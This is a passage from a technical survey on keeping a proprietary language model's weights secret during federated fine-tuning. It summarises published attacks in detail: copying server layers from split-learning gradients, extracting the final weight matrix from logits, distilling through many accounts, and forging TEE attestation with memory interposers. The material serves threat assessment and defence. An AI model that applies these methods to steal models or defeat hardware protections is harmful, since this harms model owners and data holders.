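3. The attacker tries several approaches, such as training the proxy further, training replacements for missing parts and distilling the company's answers into it. It chooses the best result on data that is separate from the final test.
4. The researchers score that model on the new medical task, on general knowledge and on problems that require a written solution. If they are concerned about rehearsed attacks, they also measure how often it agrees with the original.
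5. They repeat the work with the same budget and equal care, but give the attacker the best open-weight model instead of the proxy.

The estimated leak is the score of an attacker who has the proxy minus the score of one who has the open-weight model. If the first reaches 74% on the medical test and the second reaches 71%, the proxy has added three percentage points. This difference corresponds to ε in the guarantee described earlier, but it is an estimate, not a bound. The true leak could be larger if a better attack exists that nobody tried, and the estimate could be too high if the open-weight model was poorly tuned, so the comparison must put equal effort into both attackers.

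Researchers usually substitute a public model for the company's secret one, so they have to exclude that model and its close relatives from the open-weight models available to the attacker. Otherwise, the attacker could download the protected weights or something close to them. The attacker should also be allowed to combine an open-weight model with the proxy, for example by using the open-weight model as a teacher, since a real client could do so.

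Several studies have carried out parts of this test, though not for this purpose. Xu, Lu and colleagues varied the training budget and included a baseline without the inherited weights, but it started from random weights rather than an open-weight model. Xia and colleagues compared their repaired models with open models of similar size. Shrestha and colleagues measured how much the complete model's answers help and tested written reasoning. Fan and colleagues scored the proxy after training on the new task, but not after any further repair.

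None of the federated proxy papers described here combines these steps, and none measures what clients gain by pooling or saving their downloads. Such a test is feasible, since one attack under the budget above takes about 1,300 GPU-hours, and much smaller budgets would still be informative for proxies of GPT-2 or the 1-billion-parameter Llama. Results at several budgets would be best, because the advantage of the inherited Llama weights fell from 12 points to 2 as training increased.

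The scores for the new skill and for general capability also have to come from the same model. Further training on public text may restore a proxy's general knowledge but erase some of the medicine it learned in the federation. A thief who wants both would have to mix its own records into that training. Reporting the best medical score from one attack and the best general score from another would overstate what any single stolen model can do.

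## Keeping the backbone on the server: what gradients and outputs still reveal

A client that has received a proxy can keep training it for years. The company can avoid this by keeping most or all of its model on its own machines and only answering the hospitals' messages. In split learning, the hospitals run a few blocks of the model and the company runs the rest. In proxy-tuning, the hospitals train a small separate model, and the company uses it to steer the large one.

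### One training step in split learning

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning*, call the usual layout for language models U-shaped, because the computation goes from the client to the server and back. The client holds the first blocks (the head) and the last blocks (the tail), and the server holds the middle. One training step in the protocol of Jin and colleagues, without their added defence, works as follows:

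1. The hospital runs its text x through the head and sends the activations s = head(x), one vector per token.
2. The company runs its blocks and returns t = middle(s).
3. The hospital runs the tail, compares the predictions with the words that actually came next, and updates the tail. It sends back ∂ℓ/∂t, the gradient of the loss with respect to t.
4. The company passes this gradient back through its blocks and returns ∂ℓ/∂s = Jᵀ ∂ℓ/∂t, where J is the matrix that describes how each number in t changes with each number in s.
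5. The hospital uses this gradient to update the head.

After several steps, the hospitals send in their heads and tails, and the company averages them. The middle never changes.

| | Hospital | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Patient text | Has it | Does not receive it |
| Weights of the head and tail | Has them | Receives them every round |
| Weights of the middle | Does not receive them | Has them |
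| s, t and their two gradients | Sees all of them | Sees all of them |

If the middle were a single matrix, a hospital could recover it one column at a time by sending vectors with a 1 in one position and 0 elsewhere. Gradients would reveal the matrix just as easily. These shortcuts don't work on a stack of transformer blocks, because what each block does depends on its input.

The amount of data is not much of an obstacle to an attacker, though. In Llama 2 7B, each vector has 4,096 numbers. At 16-bit precision, the company returns about 16 KB per token in steps 2 and 4 combined, or 16 GB per million tokens, which is more than the model's weights take up. A client that collects only low-rank adapters receives far too little data to determine the backbone, but a split-learning client may receive enough. That does not necessarily mean it could work out the weights or a good substitute for them.

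### Copying the server's layers of an image classifier

In the main study of this question, Li and colleagues attacked image classifiers from the client's side. Their clients hold only the first layers and receive gradients but no predictions.

All five of their attacks keep the client's layers and train new layers to replace the server's. They differ in the training material:

- Craft-ME starts from random noise and uses the returned gradients to alter it until the server's model confidently gives it a chosen label. The attacker then trains on these images.
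- GAN-ME trains a generator network to produce such images in bulk.
- GM-ME takes similar images from another collection, requests a gradient for every possible label, and trains the copy to return the same gradients.
- Train-ME trains on a small part of the real training data and requests no extra gradients.
- SoftTrain-ME adds estimates, derived from gradients, of how similar the wrong labels are to the right one.

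The main target was VGG-11, an 11-layer network that classified 91.89% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. The table shows the accuracy of the copies when the federation was fine-tuning an already trained model. The attackers could request up to 100,000 gradients, and those with real data had 1,000 images.

| Attack | Server holds 2 layers | 5 layers | 8 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Craft-ME | 91.64% | 83.46% | 35.48% |
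| GAN-ME | 91.86% | 84.93% | 18.82% |
| GM-ME | 92.02% | 80.28% | 12.45% |
| Train-ME | 92.05% | 90.82% | 70.28% |
| SoftTrain-ME | 91.99% | 90.48% | 71.32% |
| New model, without the client's layers | 49.64% | 49.64% | 49.64% |

These figures slightly favour the attacker, because Li and colleagues tried several settings for each attack and reported the best result. With five layers on the server, Train-ME's copy came within about a percentage point of the original's accuracy and gave the same label as the original on 94.84% of test images. With eight layers on the server, agreement fell to 71.79%.

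Train-ME doesn't use the server's responses, so its success comes from the layers the client already holds. When the server held five layers, having the client's layers improved the result by 41 percentage points for an attacker with 1,000 images. SoftTrain-ME, which uses the gradients, did about as well. Gradients mattered for attackers without real data, who could copy the server's layers almost perfectly when there were two but failed when there were eight.

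The copies were worse on harder tasks. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, Train-ME's copy scored more than 20 points below the original with five layers at the server. On ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, the gap was about 10 points even with only two layers at the server. Train-ME still worked well when the attacker had images from five of CIFAR-10's ten categories, but it did much worse with images from only two. A hospital that treats only a few conditions might have the same difficulty copying a general medical model.

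### Why the company cannot simply keep more layers

Keeping more layers on the server protects the model, but it leaves the client with fewer layers to obscure its data. In an image network, each layer discards some detail. After one or two layers, the activations still resemble the photograph, and the server can train a network to reconstruct the photograph from them. Li and colleagues found that these reconstructions became more accurate as the server held more of the layers. They note that existing defences do not work well when the client has fewer than three of VGG-11's layers.

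They suggest penalising large weights in the client's layers, which makes those layers less useful to a thief. This weakened Train-ME, but the mildest penalty they tried also lowered the original model's accuracy to 90.43%.

With language models, the clients' data is at risk even when they hold blocks at both ends. The company averages the tails, so it has a copy of the tail and can run it on t to predict the next words, which are largely the hospital's text. In Jin and colleagues' tests on mental-health conversations, this simple attack had a word-overlap score (ROUGE-1) of 0.65 to 0.71, where 1 means every word matches. The strongest attack, BiSR, also uses the gradients and scored at least 0.94 on all four models and three datasets.

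Jin and colleagues' defence, PrivPair, gives each client two small private networks. One alters s before the client sends it, and the other repairs t when it comes back. With PrivPair, BiSR's score fell to 0.27 or less, but training was somewhat less effective. On CLINC150, a test of recognising what a user wants, Llama 3.1 8B scored 61.2% before fine-tuning, 83.6% after split training without a defence and 80.2% with PrivPair in a federation of 64 clients.

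If the privacy of the client's data no longer depends on how many layers the client holds, the company could perhaps keep more of them. But PrivPair also makes it easier for a client to copy the middle of the model, because the company has to answer queries on text the client chooses, which an attacker would want. To train its two networks, the client sends public text through the company's blocks, both altered and unaltered, and compares the results. It repeats this at intervals as the model changes.

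### How far the image results carry over to language models

Language-model clients have one advantage over Li and colleagues' attackers, because they see the middle's output t and can compute the full predictions themselves. Li and colleagues blocked predictions because access to them helps attackers. When predictions were allowed, an older attack using similar images copied the model very accurately even with many layers at the server, and an attack using only noise succeeded against five layers after two million queries.

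A hospital could also save pairs of s and t and train a smaller middle to turn one into the other. A company uses the same distillation to make an emulator for offsite-tuning, but here the client does it. The frozen middle makes this easier because its outputs stay consistent throughout the project. In Li and colleagues' experiments, gradient matching failed when the server's layers were still changing.

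In other respects, the hospital's task is much harder. It has to replace most of a large model, and a few end blocks are a poor starting point. Xu, Lu and colleagues found that keeping only 2 of Llama's 32 blocks gave no advantage over random weights after long training, although they had no recorded activations to learn from. The hospital's own records may also provide too little training data. Three passes through 10,000 notes of 500 tokens each would yield 15 million pairs, many of them nearly the same, whereas Xiao and colleagues distilled their emulators on roughly ten billion tokens.

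A dishonest hospital could send far more text than it trains on, but the company would see the traffic. It can cap queries and stop answering when the project ends, which it can't do with a proxy. The cap would have to be strict if the server held only a few layers, because most of Li and colleagues' attacks that used no training data still succeeded with 1,000 to 10,000 gradients when the server held fewer than four.

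Li and several of the same colleagues published another attack on the server's layers, EMGAN, in 2024, which *Server-Enforced Watermarking in U-Shaped Split Federated Learning* (2025) cites. Research on language models has mostly studied threats from the server instead. Jin and colleagues consider proprietary models but guard only against the server. Liu and colleagues' survey sorts attacks into seven groups, including text recovery and backdoors, but none covers a client copying the server's layers. In *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning* (2025), "functionality stealing" means that the server copies the client's part.

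Other recent papers also study threats to the clients' data:

- *Gradient Mirage* (2026) assumes a server that follows the protocol but tries to reconstruct private text.
- In *FedSEA-LLaMA* (2025), a malicious client helps the server to read another client's text.
- The attacker in *What Gradients Add to Text Leakage in Split Language Models* (2026) watches the traffic of a split GPT-2 and has a copy of the client's layers, but never obtains the server's.

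None of these studies measures how well a client could rebuild the middle of a language model. Keeping the middle secret therefore depends on it being hard to rebuild, which nobody in this literature has seriously tried to do.

The choice of which blocks to give the clients is also meant to protect data. *Safely Learning with Private Data* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) puts the first and last blocks on the clients so that the server cannot attack the gradients of the word embeddings. A company concerned about its model would want to know which blocks help a thief least, and those may not be the first and last.

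### Steering the large model with a small one

Proxy-tuning avoids giving clients any part of the backbone. The hospitals train a small model, and the company uses the change in its predictions to adjust those of the large model. *FedPT* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) turned this into a federated method.

Before a language model picks a word, it gives every word in its vocabulary a score, called a *logit*. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. If z_large are the large model's scores, z_small those of the small model before training and z_tuned those after training, the steered scores are

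z = z_large + α (z_tuned − z_small)

where α sets the strength of the correction. For example, suppose the models choose between three words for a gap in a clinical note, and α is 1:

| | aspirin | heparin | water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model's scores | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Small model before training | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Small model after training | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Change in the small model | −0.5 | +1.0 | 0 |
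| Steered scores | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0 |

The probability of "heparin" rises from 24% to 57% and that of "aspirin" falls from 67% to 35%, while the large model's weights do not change.

The two models must share a vocabulary so that their scores refer to the same tokens, but they need not share any weights. If a public model already uses the company's vocabulary, the company can send that model to clients. Otherwise, it has to train a small model that does.

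In each round of FedPT, the clients train the small model and the server averages the results, as in ordinary federated averaging. The server then uses public text to distill the steered large model into the small one, and sends the improved small model to the clients. Gao and colleagues tested this on an instruction-following task with LLaMA 7B as the small model and LLaMA 13B as the large one, using ten clients and 20 rounds. The table shows Rouge-L scores on three test sets. Rouge-L measures how closely answers follow the wording of reference answers, on a scale of 0 to 100.

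| | Dolly | SelfInst | S-NI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, untuned | 9.7 | 7.3 | 8.8 |
| 7B, ordinary federated training | 23.3 | 17.6 | 25.9 |
| 13B, steered without distillation | 23.5 | 18.9 | 26.7 |
| 13B, steered with FedPT | 23.8 | 19.1 | 28.7 |
| 13B, ordinary federated training | 24.5 | 19.0 | 29.9 |

The company's steered model performs almost as well as a 13B model that the clients train directly. The clients' own 7B model is not far behind, trailing the steered model by half a point on Dolly. The gap was larger when GPT-4 judged the answers. On Dolly, the 7B model scored 57.7 and the steered model 65.4, and on S-NI they scored 50.7 and 61.6.

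FedPT protects the backbone's weights completely from the clients, but it gives them much of the new skill. Distillation also gives them some of the large model's behaviour. The company could leave distillation out, which would have lowered scores by 0.3 points on Dolly and 2.0 on S-NI. The clients would then receive nothing from the large model, and any leak of general capability would be limited to the small model that the company chose to send.

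*Prada* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula, with α = 1, for a single client that keeps its tuned model private. At run time, the client sends its prompt to the company, receives the large model's scores for the next token, adds the correction and sends back the chosen token. Repeating this for every token is slow. With Qwen2.5-7B as the large model, answers to school mathematics problems took 206 milliseconds per token, compared with 58 for a plain query. A version that handles several tokens at a time took 131.

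A 1.5-billion-parameter model from the same family raised the score on those problems from 77.4% to 81.2%, close to the 82.4% from fine-tuning the large model directly. Offsite-tuning lowered the original score to 74.1%. Wang and colleagues' table includes exceptions to their claim that Prada consistently beat offsite-tuning on the Llama models. For Llama 2 13B on MMLU, the academic exam, offsite-tuning scored 60.2%, while Prada with the older Llama 7B as its small model scored 55.8%. The table also omits the tuned small models' own scores, so it is hard to tell how much the large model contributed.

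Wang and colleagues rate Prada as fully protecting both data privacy and model privacy. The training records stay with the client, but the client sends out its prompts, which at a hospital would often contain patient records. Model privacy is also incomplete, because the client receives the large model's scores for every word in the vocabulary.

### What the scores reveal about the last layer

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) showed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* that the scores a model outputs for the words in its vocabulary reveal its final weight matrix, apart from an ambiguity that nobody can resolve from outputs. The final layer multiplies an internal vector h by a matrix W to produce the scores, Wh. A vocabulary has tens of thousands of words, but h has only a few thousand entries, so the scores cannot all vary independently.

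Suppose the vocabulary has three words, h has two entries, and W has the rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The third score is then always the sum of the first two. An attacker who sees the scores (2, 1, 3), (0, 4, 4) and (5, −1, 4) can notice this and conclude that h has two entries. For a real model, an attacker collects more score vectors than h has entries, stacks them in a matrix and computes its singular values. The number of values clearly above zero is the length of h.

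The same computation gives W multiplied by an unknown square matrix G. The attacker cannot remove G, because a model with final matrix WG and internal vectors G⁻¹h would produce the same scores. After allowing for G, the typical error for LLaMA 65B was 0.00005 per weight, compared with 0.02 for a random guess.

Carlini and colleagues knew of no commercial service that returned all the scores, but some returned the log-probabilities of the top few words and let users add a bias to chosen words. An attacker could use the bias to push any word into the visible list, work out its score, and repeat this for the whole vocabulary. The team extracted the final matrices of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20. It also found the length of h for GPT-3.5-turbo and estimated that extracting the full matrix would cost under $2,000. OpenAI and Google changed their services after the team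 told them about the attack.

A Prada client would not need these tricks, because the protocol gives it all the scores. If h has 4,096 entries, slightly more than 4,096 predictions should be enough, which is about 3,000 words of ordinary answers. Wang and colleagues also describe a variant in which the client sends its trained adapters to the company, which computes the answers itself. This would hide the scores from the client, but the company would then hold adapters trained on the client's private data.

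The final matrix has 131 million weights in LLaMA 7B, about 2% of the total, and makes up about 0.4% of LLaMA 65B. In U-shaped split learning, the client already has this matrix as part of the tail. Carlini and colleagues extract no deeper layers, and they explain that earlier methods for exact extraction cannot handle attention, models of this size or inputs made of words.

### Distillation from ordinary answers

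An attacker who wants the model's abilities can train another model on its answers, without seeing any scores. This threat exists even if the company never federates, since every paying customer receives answers. Shrestha and colleagues found that the complete model's answers are also useful for repairing a damaged copy, so an attacker can use them to improve a leaked proxy.

Companies face this in practice. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) cites a report by Anthropic of large campaigns that used many accounts to distill a few valuable skills, including reasoning, coding and using software tools. It also explains why existing defences are unsatisfactory. Altering the answers makes them worse for honest users. Watermarks can help prove afterwards that somebody trained on the answers, but do not prevent it. Monitoring can detect an account that asks too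 many questions, but an attacker can spread the questions over hundreds of accounts.

Their own defence, LADS, changes only the random numbers a model uses to pick its words. It computes them from the meaning of the question and how many similar questions the account has already asked. A single account gets the same variety of answers as it would without LADS. But if an attacker uses 50 accounts and each asks its first question on the same subject, they all get the same random numbers. Identical questions then produce identical answers, and the attacker collects many near-duplicates.

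In a simplified version without prompts, having K accounts helps the attacker no more than having one. Diao and colleagues prove a bound on the gap between a copy's error on the collected answers and its error in general. With T queries per account, the bound normally shrinks in proportion to 1/√(KT), but under LADS it shrinks only in proportion to 1/√T. For 50 accounts, LADS therefore makes the bound about seven times as large. In experiments with a Qwen model of 397 billion parameters as the teacher, LADS also made smaller student models noticeably worse at mathematics and programming.

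This would hinder a group of hospitals that pooled their answers, but a single hospital with one account could distill as well as before until it reached its query limit. LADS also works only on words sampled at random, so it could not protect a server that returns scores or activations, which are computed without sampling.

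## Sealed hardware and encryption as alternatives to a proxy

The company could also send its complete model to a hospital, locked inside hardware that runs the model without letting the hospital read it. A *trusted execution environment* (TEE), a processor feature made for this purpose, encrypts what it writes to memory and blocks access by all other software on the machine, including the operating system. The server versions, such as Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system.

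### Training a model that the hospital cannot read

NVIDIA's *IP Protection Security Architecture with FLARE and Confidential Computing* describes how the company's federated learning software, FLARE, can do this at the client. The current version requires an AMD processor and an NVIDIA GPU. In the hospital example, it would work as follows:

1. The project's administrator builds a virtual machine with the training program and the company's model on an encrypted disk. Nobody can log in to it, and it can use only approved network connections.
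2. The hospital starts the virtual machine on its own server and attaches a disk of patient records.
3. The processor computes a fingerprint of the software that is starting up and signs it with a key that the chip's maker vouches for. This is *remote attestation*.
4. A key server outside the hospital checks the signature and the fingerprint. If both are correct, it sends the disk's decryption key to the virtual machine.
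5. The virtual machine unlocks the model in protected memory and checks the GPU in a similar way.
6. It trains on the records and returns the update over an encrypted connection. Only the project's administrator may download the resulting model.

If the hospital alters the start-up software, the fingerprint changes and the key server refuses to send the key.

Because training uses the real weights, the company avoids the quality loss that comes with a proxy. The hospital gets no copy of any kind, but it has to let a program it cannot inspect run on its patients' records. NVIDIA's design therefore requires a review of all code beforehand and allows no custom code later. The company has to trust whoever builds the virtual machine and runs the key server. It also has to keep sensitive information out of the log files, which the hospital can read.

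Alternatives to FLARE include the OpenFL framework, which Intel describes running in TEEs, and the research prototype *ExclaveFL* (2024), which slowed federated training by at most 9%.

The slowdown on current GPUs is also moderate. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the same eight-GPU server with protection on and off. With protection on, training a 41-billion-parameter model took 15.8 seconds per step instead of 13.95, or 13% longer, and a second model took 11% longer. With 8-bit arithmetic, the overhead rose to 24%. The GPUs calculated as fast as before, and the delay came from encrypting the data they sent one another. A hospital that fine-tunes on one GPU would avoid that traffic, though Asad and Grunseid did not test this.

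Protection reduces performance by 1–3% when running a finished model with well-chosen settings, and by 30–40% with the standard software. On the older H100 GPU, *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) measured delays of 21–30%. Loading a model is especially slow because the weights have to cross an encrypted link. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) found that throughput was 45–70% higher without protection when models were repeatedly swapped in and out of an H100. Fine-tuning, however, needs to load the model only once per session.

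### The hospital owns the machine

Intel and AMD designed their server TEEs for data centres where the operator guards the machines. In the hospital example, the possible thief has the machine in its own server room and can open the case.

In 2025, several teams attacked sealed hardware with interposers, which are add-on boards that sit between a memory module and its slot, where they can tap the signals going to and from the processor. KU Leuven's Battering RAM attack, which worked on older DDR4 memory, used a board that cost under 50 euros, according to the university. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) attacked servers that use current DDR5 memory, with second-hand equipment that cost less than $1,000.

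TEE.fail exploits a weakness in how server processors encrypt memory: the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text, so an observer can recognise repeated values without decrypting them. Chuang and colleagues used these patterns to extract an attestation key from an Intel machine that counted as fully up to date. The key let them sign false reports, and they passed NVIDIA's GPU attestation while running programs without any protection.

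*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) reports another weakness in server TEEs, which cannot check whether encrypted memory is current. The team's $159 board silently discards selected writes, so the processor continues with old data. An attacker has to open the machine once, briefly, and can then carry out the rest of the attack in software. On Intel TDX, the team could get its own virtual machine to pass attestation as a trusted one.

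A hospital that can forge a report can get the model without breaking into the company's virtual machine. It can present an ordinary machine as a sealed one, and the key server will send it the key to the entire model. A successful attack on sealed hardware therefore exposes far more than a proxy would.

Some attacks need no physical access. XCA's *Mior* (2026) allows whoever controls the host software to read protected memory on AMD's SEV-SNP or forge attestation reports, and *SKYFALL* also extracts data from AMD's protected virtual machines. Intel and AMD have fixed some earlier flaws with software updates, and a key server can reject machines that have not installed them. The interposer attacks are harder to fix because, according to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that it cannot change the memory encryption of existing processors through an update.

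Both manufacturers exclude these attacks from their security guarantees. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that AMD plans no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope. Intel (2025) took the same position on the DDR4 attacks, and Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) extended it to DDR5. Intel recommended a stronger integrity mode against Battering RAM, but De Meulemeester and colleagues report that DDRop could forge attestation in that mode too.

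The security expert Bruce Schneier objected that physical access is exactly what secure enclaves are supposed to withstand (Schneier, 2025, *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*). The manufacturers' position is reasonable for a guarded data centre, but it does not help a company whose possible attacker owns the server.

NVIDIA's GPU threat model similarly excludes opening the chip package to probe its memory, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025). Sources disagree on whether newer GPUs encrypt that memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) describes memory encryption as an improvement in the Blackwell generation, while *CloakLM* (2026) describes the weights in that memory as unencrypted and protected only by access control.

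One response is to check who manages a machine as well as what it runs. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) proposes that organisations issue a certificate for each of their processors, which adds about five milliseconds to attestation. This works if the company trusts the organisation, but a certificate from the hospital would only confirm that the machine belongs to the party the company is worried about.

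The two sides could instead use a data centre that neither of them controls. The hospital would upload its records and the company its model, both encrypted. Both sides would then depend on the operator's physical security and staff, and hospitals whose rules forbid cloud services for patient data could not take part. Google's keyboard system uses Google's own data centres, so the model's owner physically controls the machines that decrypt users' data.

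### Shielding some layers and scrambling the rest

Many devices have a small, slow TEE and an unprotected GPU. For these, researchers have proposed keeping the most sensitive weights in the TEE and running the rest on the GPU, often in scrambled form. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) describes many variants. ShadowNet reorders and rescales parts of the model. NNSplitter alters about 0.002% of the weights and keeps their true values in the TEE.

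Scrambling the weights is weak protection if the attacker has a similar public model. Suppose a secret matrix contains the column (0.40, −0.10, 0.20), and the company doubles it and moves it elsewhere in the matrix. The attacker sees (0.80, −0.20, 0.40). If the matching column in the public model is (0.41, −0.09, 0.19), the cosine between that column and the scrambled one is 0.999, which identifies the match. The ratio of their lengths is about 1.99, and dividing the scrambled column by this ratio restores the original to within 1%. The ArrowMatch attack uses this kind of matching against schemes that only reorder and rescale the weights. Newer schemes also add a mask to the weights.

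*TEESlice* (2024) tested earlier designs that shield only part of the model against attackers with public pretrained models, and found that they did not provide the promised security. Its method splits the model before training, so that small slices inside the TEE learn everything private and the exposed part contains nothing secret. The paper reports the same protection as shielding the whole model. This would suit a consortium that builds on a public backbone, but a company with a secret backbone has no part it can safely leave outside the TEE.

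Such a company might be less vulnerable to matching, since its model may have no close public relative. However, these designs are mostly for running finished models. Fine-tuning would also send gradients through the exposed layers and change weights over time, which could give an attacker more information.

### Computing on encrypted data

Homomorphic encryption does not depend on sealed hardware. The hospital encrypts its data and keeps the key, and the company computes on the encrypted numbers without being able to read them. In a toy version, the hospital chooses the secret number 1,009 and hides the values 3 and 5 by adding random multiples of it:

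3 + 7 × 1,009 = 7,066

5 + 4 × 1,009 = 4,041

The company multiplies these by its secret weights, 2 and 4, and returns the sum, 30,296. The hospital divides by 1,009 and gets a remainder of 26, which is the correct answer, 2 × 3 + 4 × 5.

This hides the data, but not necessarily the weights. The division also gives a quotient of 30, so the hospital has two equations for the weights a and b: 3a + 5b = 26 and 7a + 4b = 30. The only solution is a = 2 and b = 4. Real schemes are much more complicated, but a company that wants to hide its weights still has to add randomness to its replies. It also can't return each layer's result separately, because a hospital that knew a layer's inputs and outputs could solve for its matrix in the same way.

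Most published systems use encryption to protect the clients' data. *Private LoRA Fine-tuning of Open-Source LLMs with Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) does this with Llama 3.2 1B, whose weights are public. In *FedShield-LLM* (2025), clients encrypt their adapter updates so that the server cannot read them individually, but they still train the model locally.

*Felid* (2026) reports fine-tuning a small BERT-style transformer entirely on encrypted data. The model had two layers, while Llama 2 7B has 32 much larger ones. One training step on 16 examples took 650 seconds, or about 41 seconds per example, which is eight times faster than earlier work. At this speed, a single pass through 10,000 examples would take 4.7 days. About 60% of the time went into refreshing the encrypted numbers, which accumulate noise with every operation and would otherwise become unreadable.

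In Felid, the server trains on the client's encrypted data without the client's help, so the data stay hidden and the client does not need the backbone. But the gradients depend on the encrypted data, so the trained adapters are encrypted too. If only the hospital has the key, the company needs the hospital to decrypt the adapters before it can use them freely. The hospital would then see the adapters, which hold the new skill, but would still lack the backbone needed to run them.

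### Splitting every number into shares

Secure multi-party computation can hide both the model and the data. The parties split each secret number into random-looking shares, such as 11 and −9 for the weight 2, and each party holds one share. They can add secret numbers by adding their own shares, but they must exchange messages to multiply.

Take the weight w = 2 and the input x = 3. In one standard method, the parties first obtain shares of two random numbers, a = 7 and b = 4, and of their product, 28. Nobody knows any of these three numbers in full. The parties then reveal w − a = −5 and x − b = −1, which tell them nothing about w or x because a and b are random. The product they want is

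wx = ab + (w − a)b + (x − b)a + (w − a)(x − b) = 28 − 20 − 7 + 5 = 6

Each party can compute its own share of this sum, and only someone who combines the shares learns that the total is 6. The company and the hospital could compute a gradient this way that neither can compute alone, and then reveal the final weights only to the company.

*PriFFT* (2025) uses a related technique to protect both the model's parameters and the clients' updates in federated fine-tuning. It reduces communication and computation, the main obstacles to using such methods on language models. The secrecy lasts only as long as the parties do not pool their shares, so if outside servers hold the shares, the company has to trust those servers not to collude.

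### Watermarks and contracts

A watermark is a hidden pattern in a model's weights or answers that the owner can later test for. As with distilled answers, it can help prove copying but does not prevent it. A contract that forbids copying and sets a penalty is a serious deterrent for an established hospital, which has a reputation and assets to lose, but a weak one for a free-rider that joined under a false name. Technical licences can be forged, and the review *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026) lists this among the known threats.

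### Compared with a proxy

The table assumes that each arrangement works as intended, and the last column lists what the company still has to rely on.

| Arrangement | What the hospital can keep | Main cost | Remaining trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy model | A degraded copy | A weaker finished model | Repairing the copy is difficult |
| TEE at the hospital | Nothing | About 10–13% slower training on eight GPUs | The chip makers, the key server and the hospital's staff |
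| TEE at a neutral data centre | Nothing | The same, and the records leave the hospital | The chip makers, the key server and the operator |
| Partial shielding | The exposed or scrambled weights | Extra work between the TEE and the GPU | The attacker cannot reconstruct the rest |
| Homomorphic encryption | Whatever it decrypts | About 41 seconds per example on a two-layer model | The encryption and the limits on replies |
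| Multi-party computation | Only agreed results | Heavy communication | Parties do not pool their shares |
| Watermark and contract | The full model | Low | Detection and the courts |

Only the two cryptographic methods could support a proof that a client's messages reveal nothing about the weights beyond the agreed results, but they are still too slow for a large language model. A TEE is fast enough and trains the real model, but an attacker who owns the machine could obtain every weight exactly. The company could limit that loss by running a proxy inside the TEE instead of the full model. A hospital would then get nothing unless it broke the hardware, and even then it would get only the degraded copy. However, the company would have to accept both the proxy's lower training quality and the cost of the hardware.
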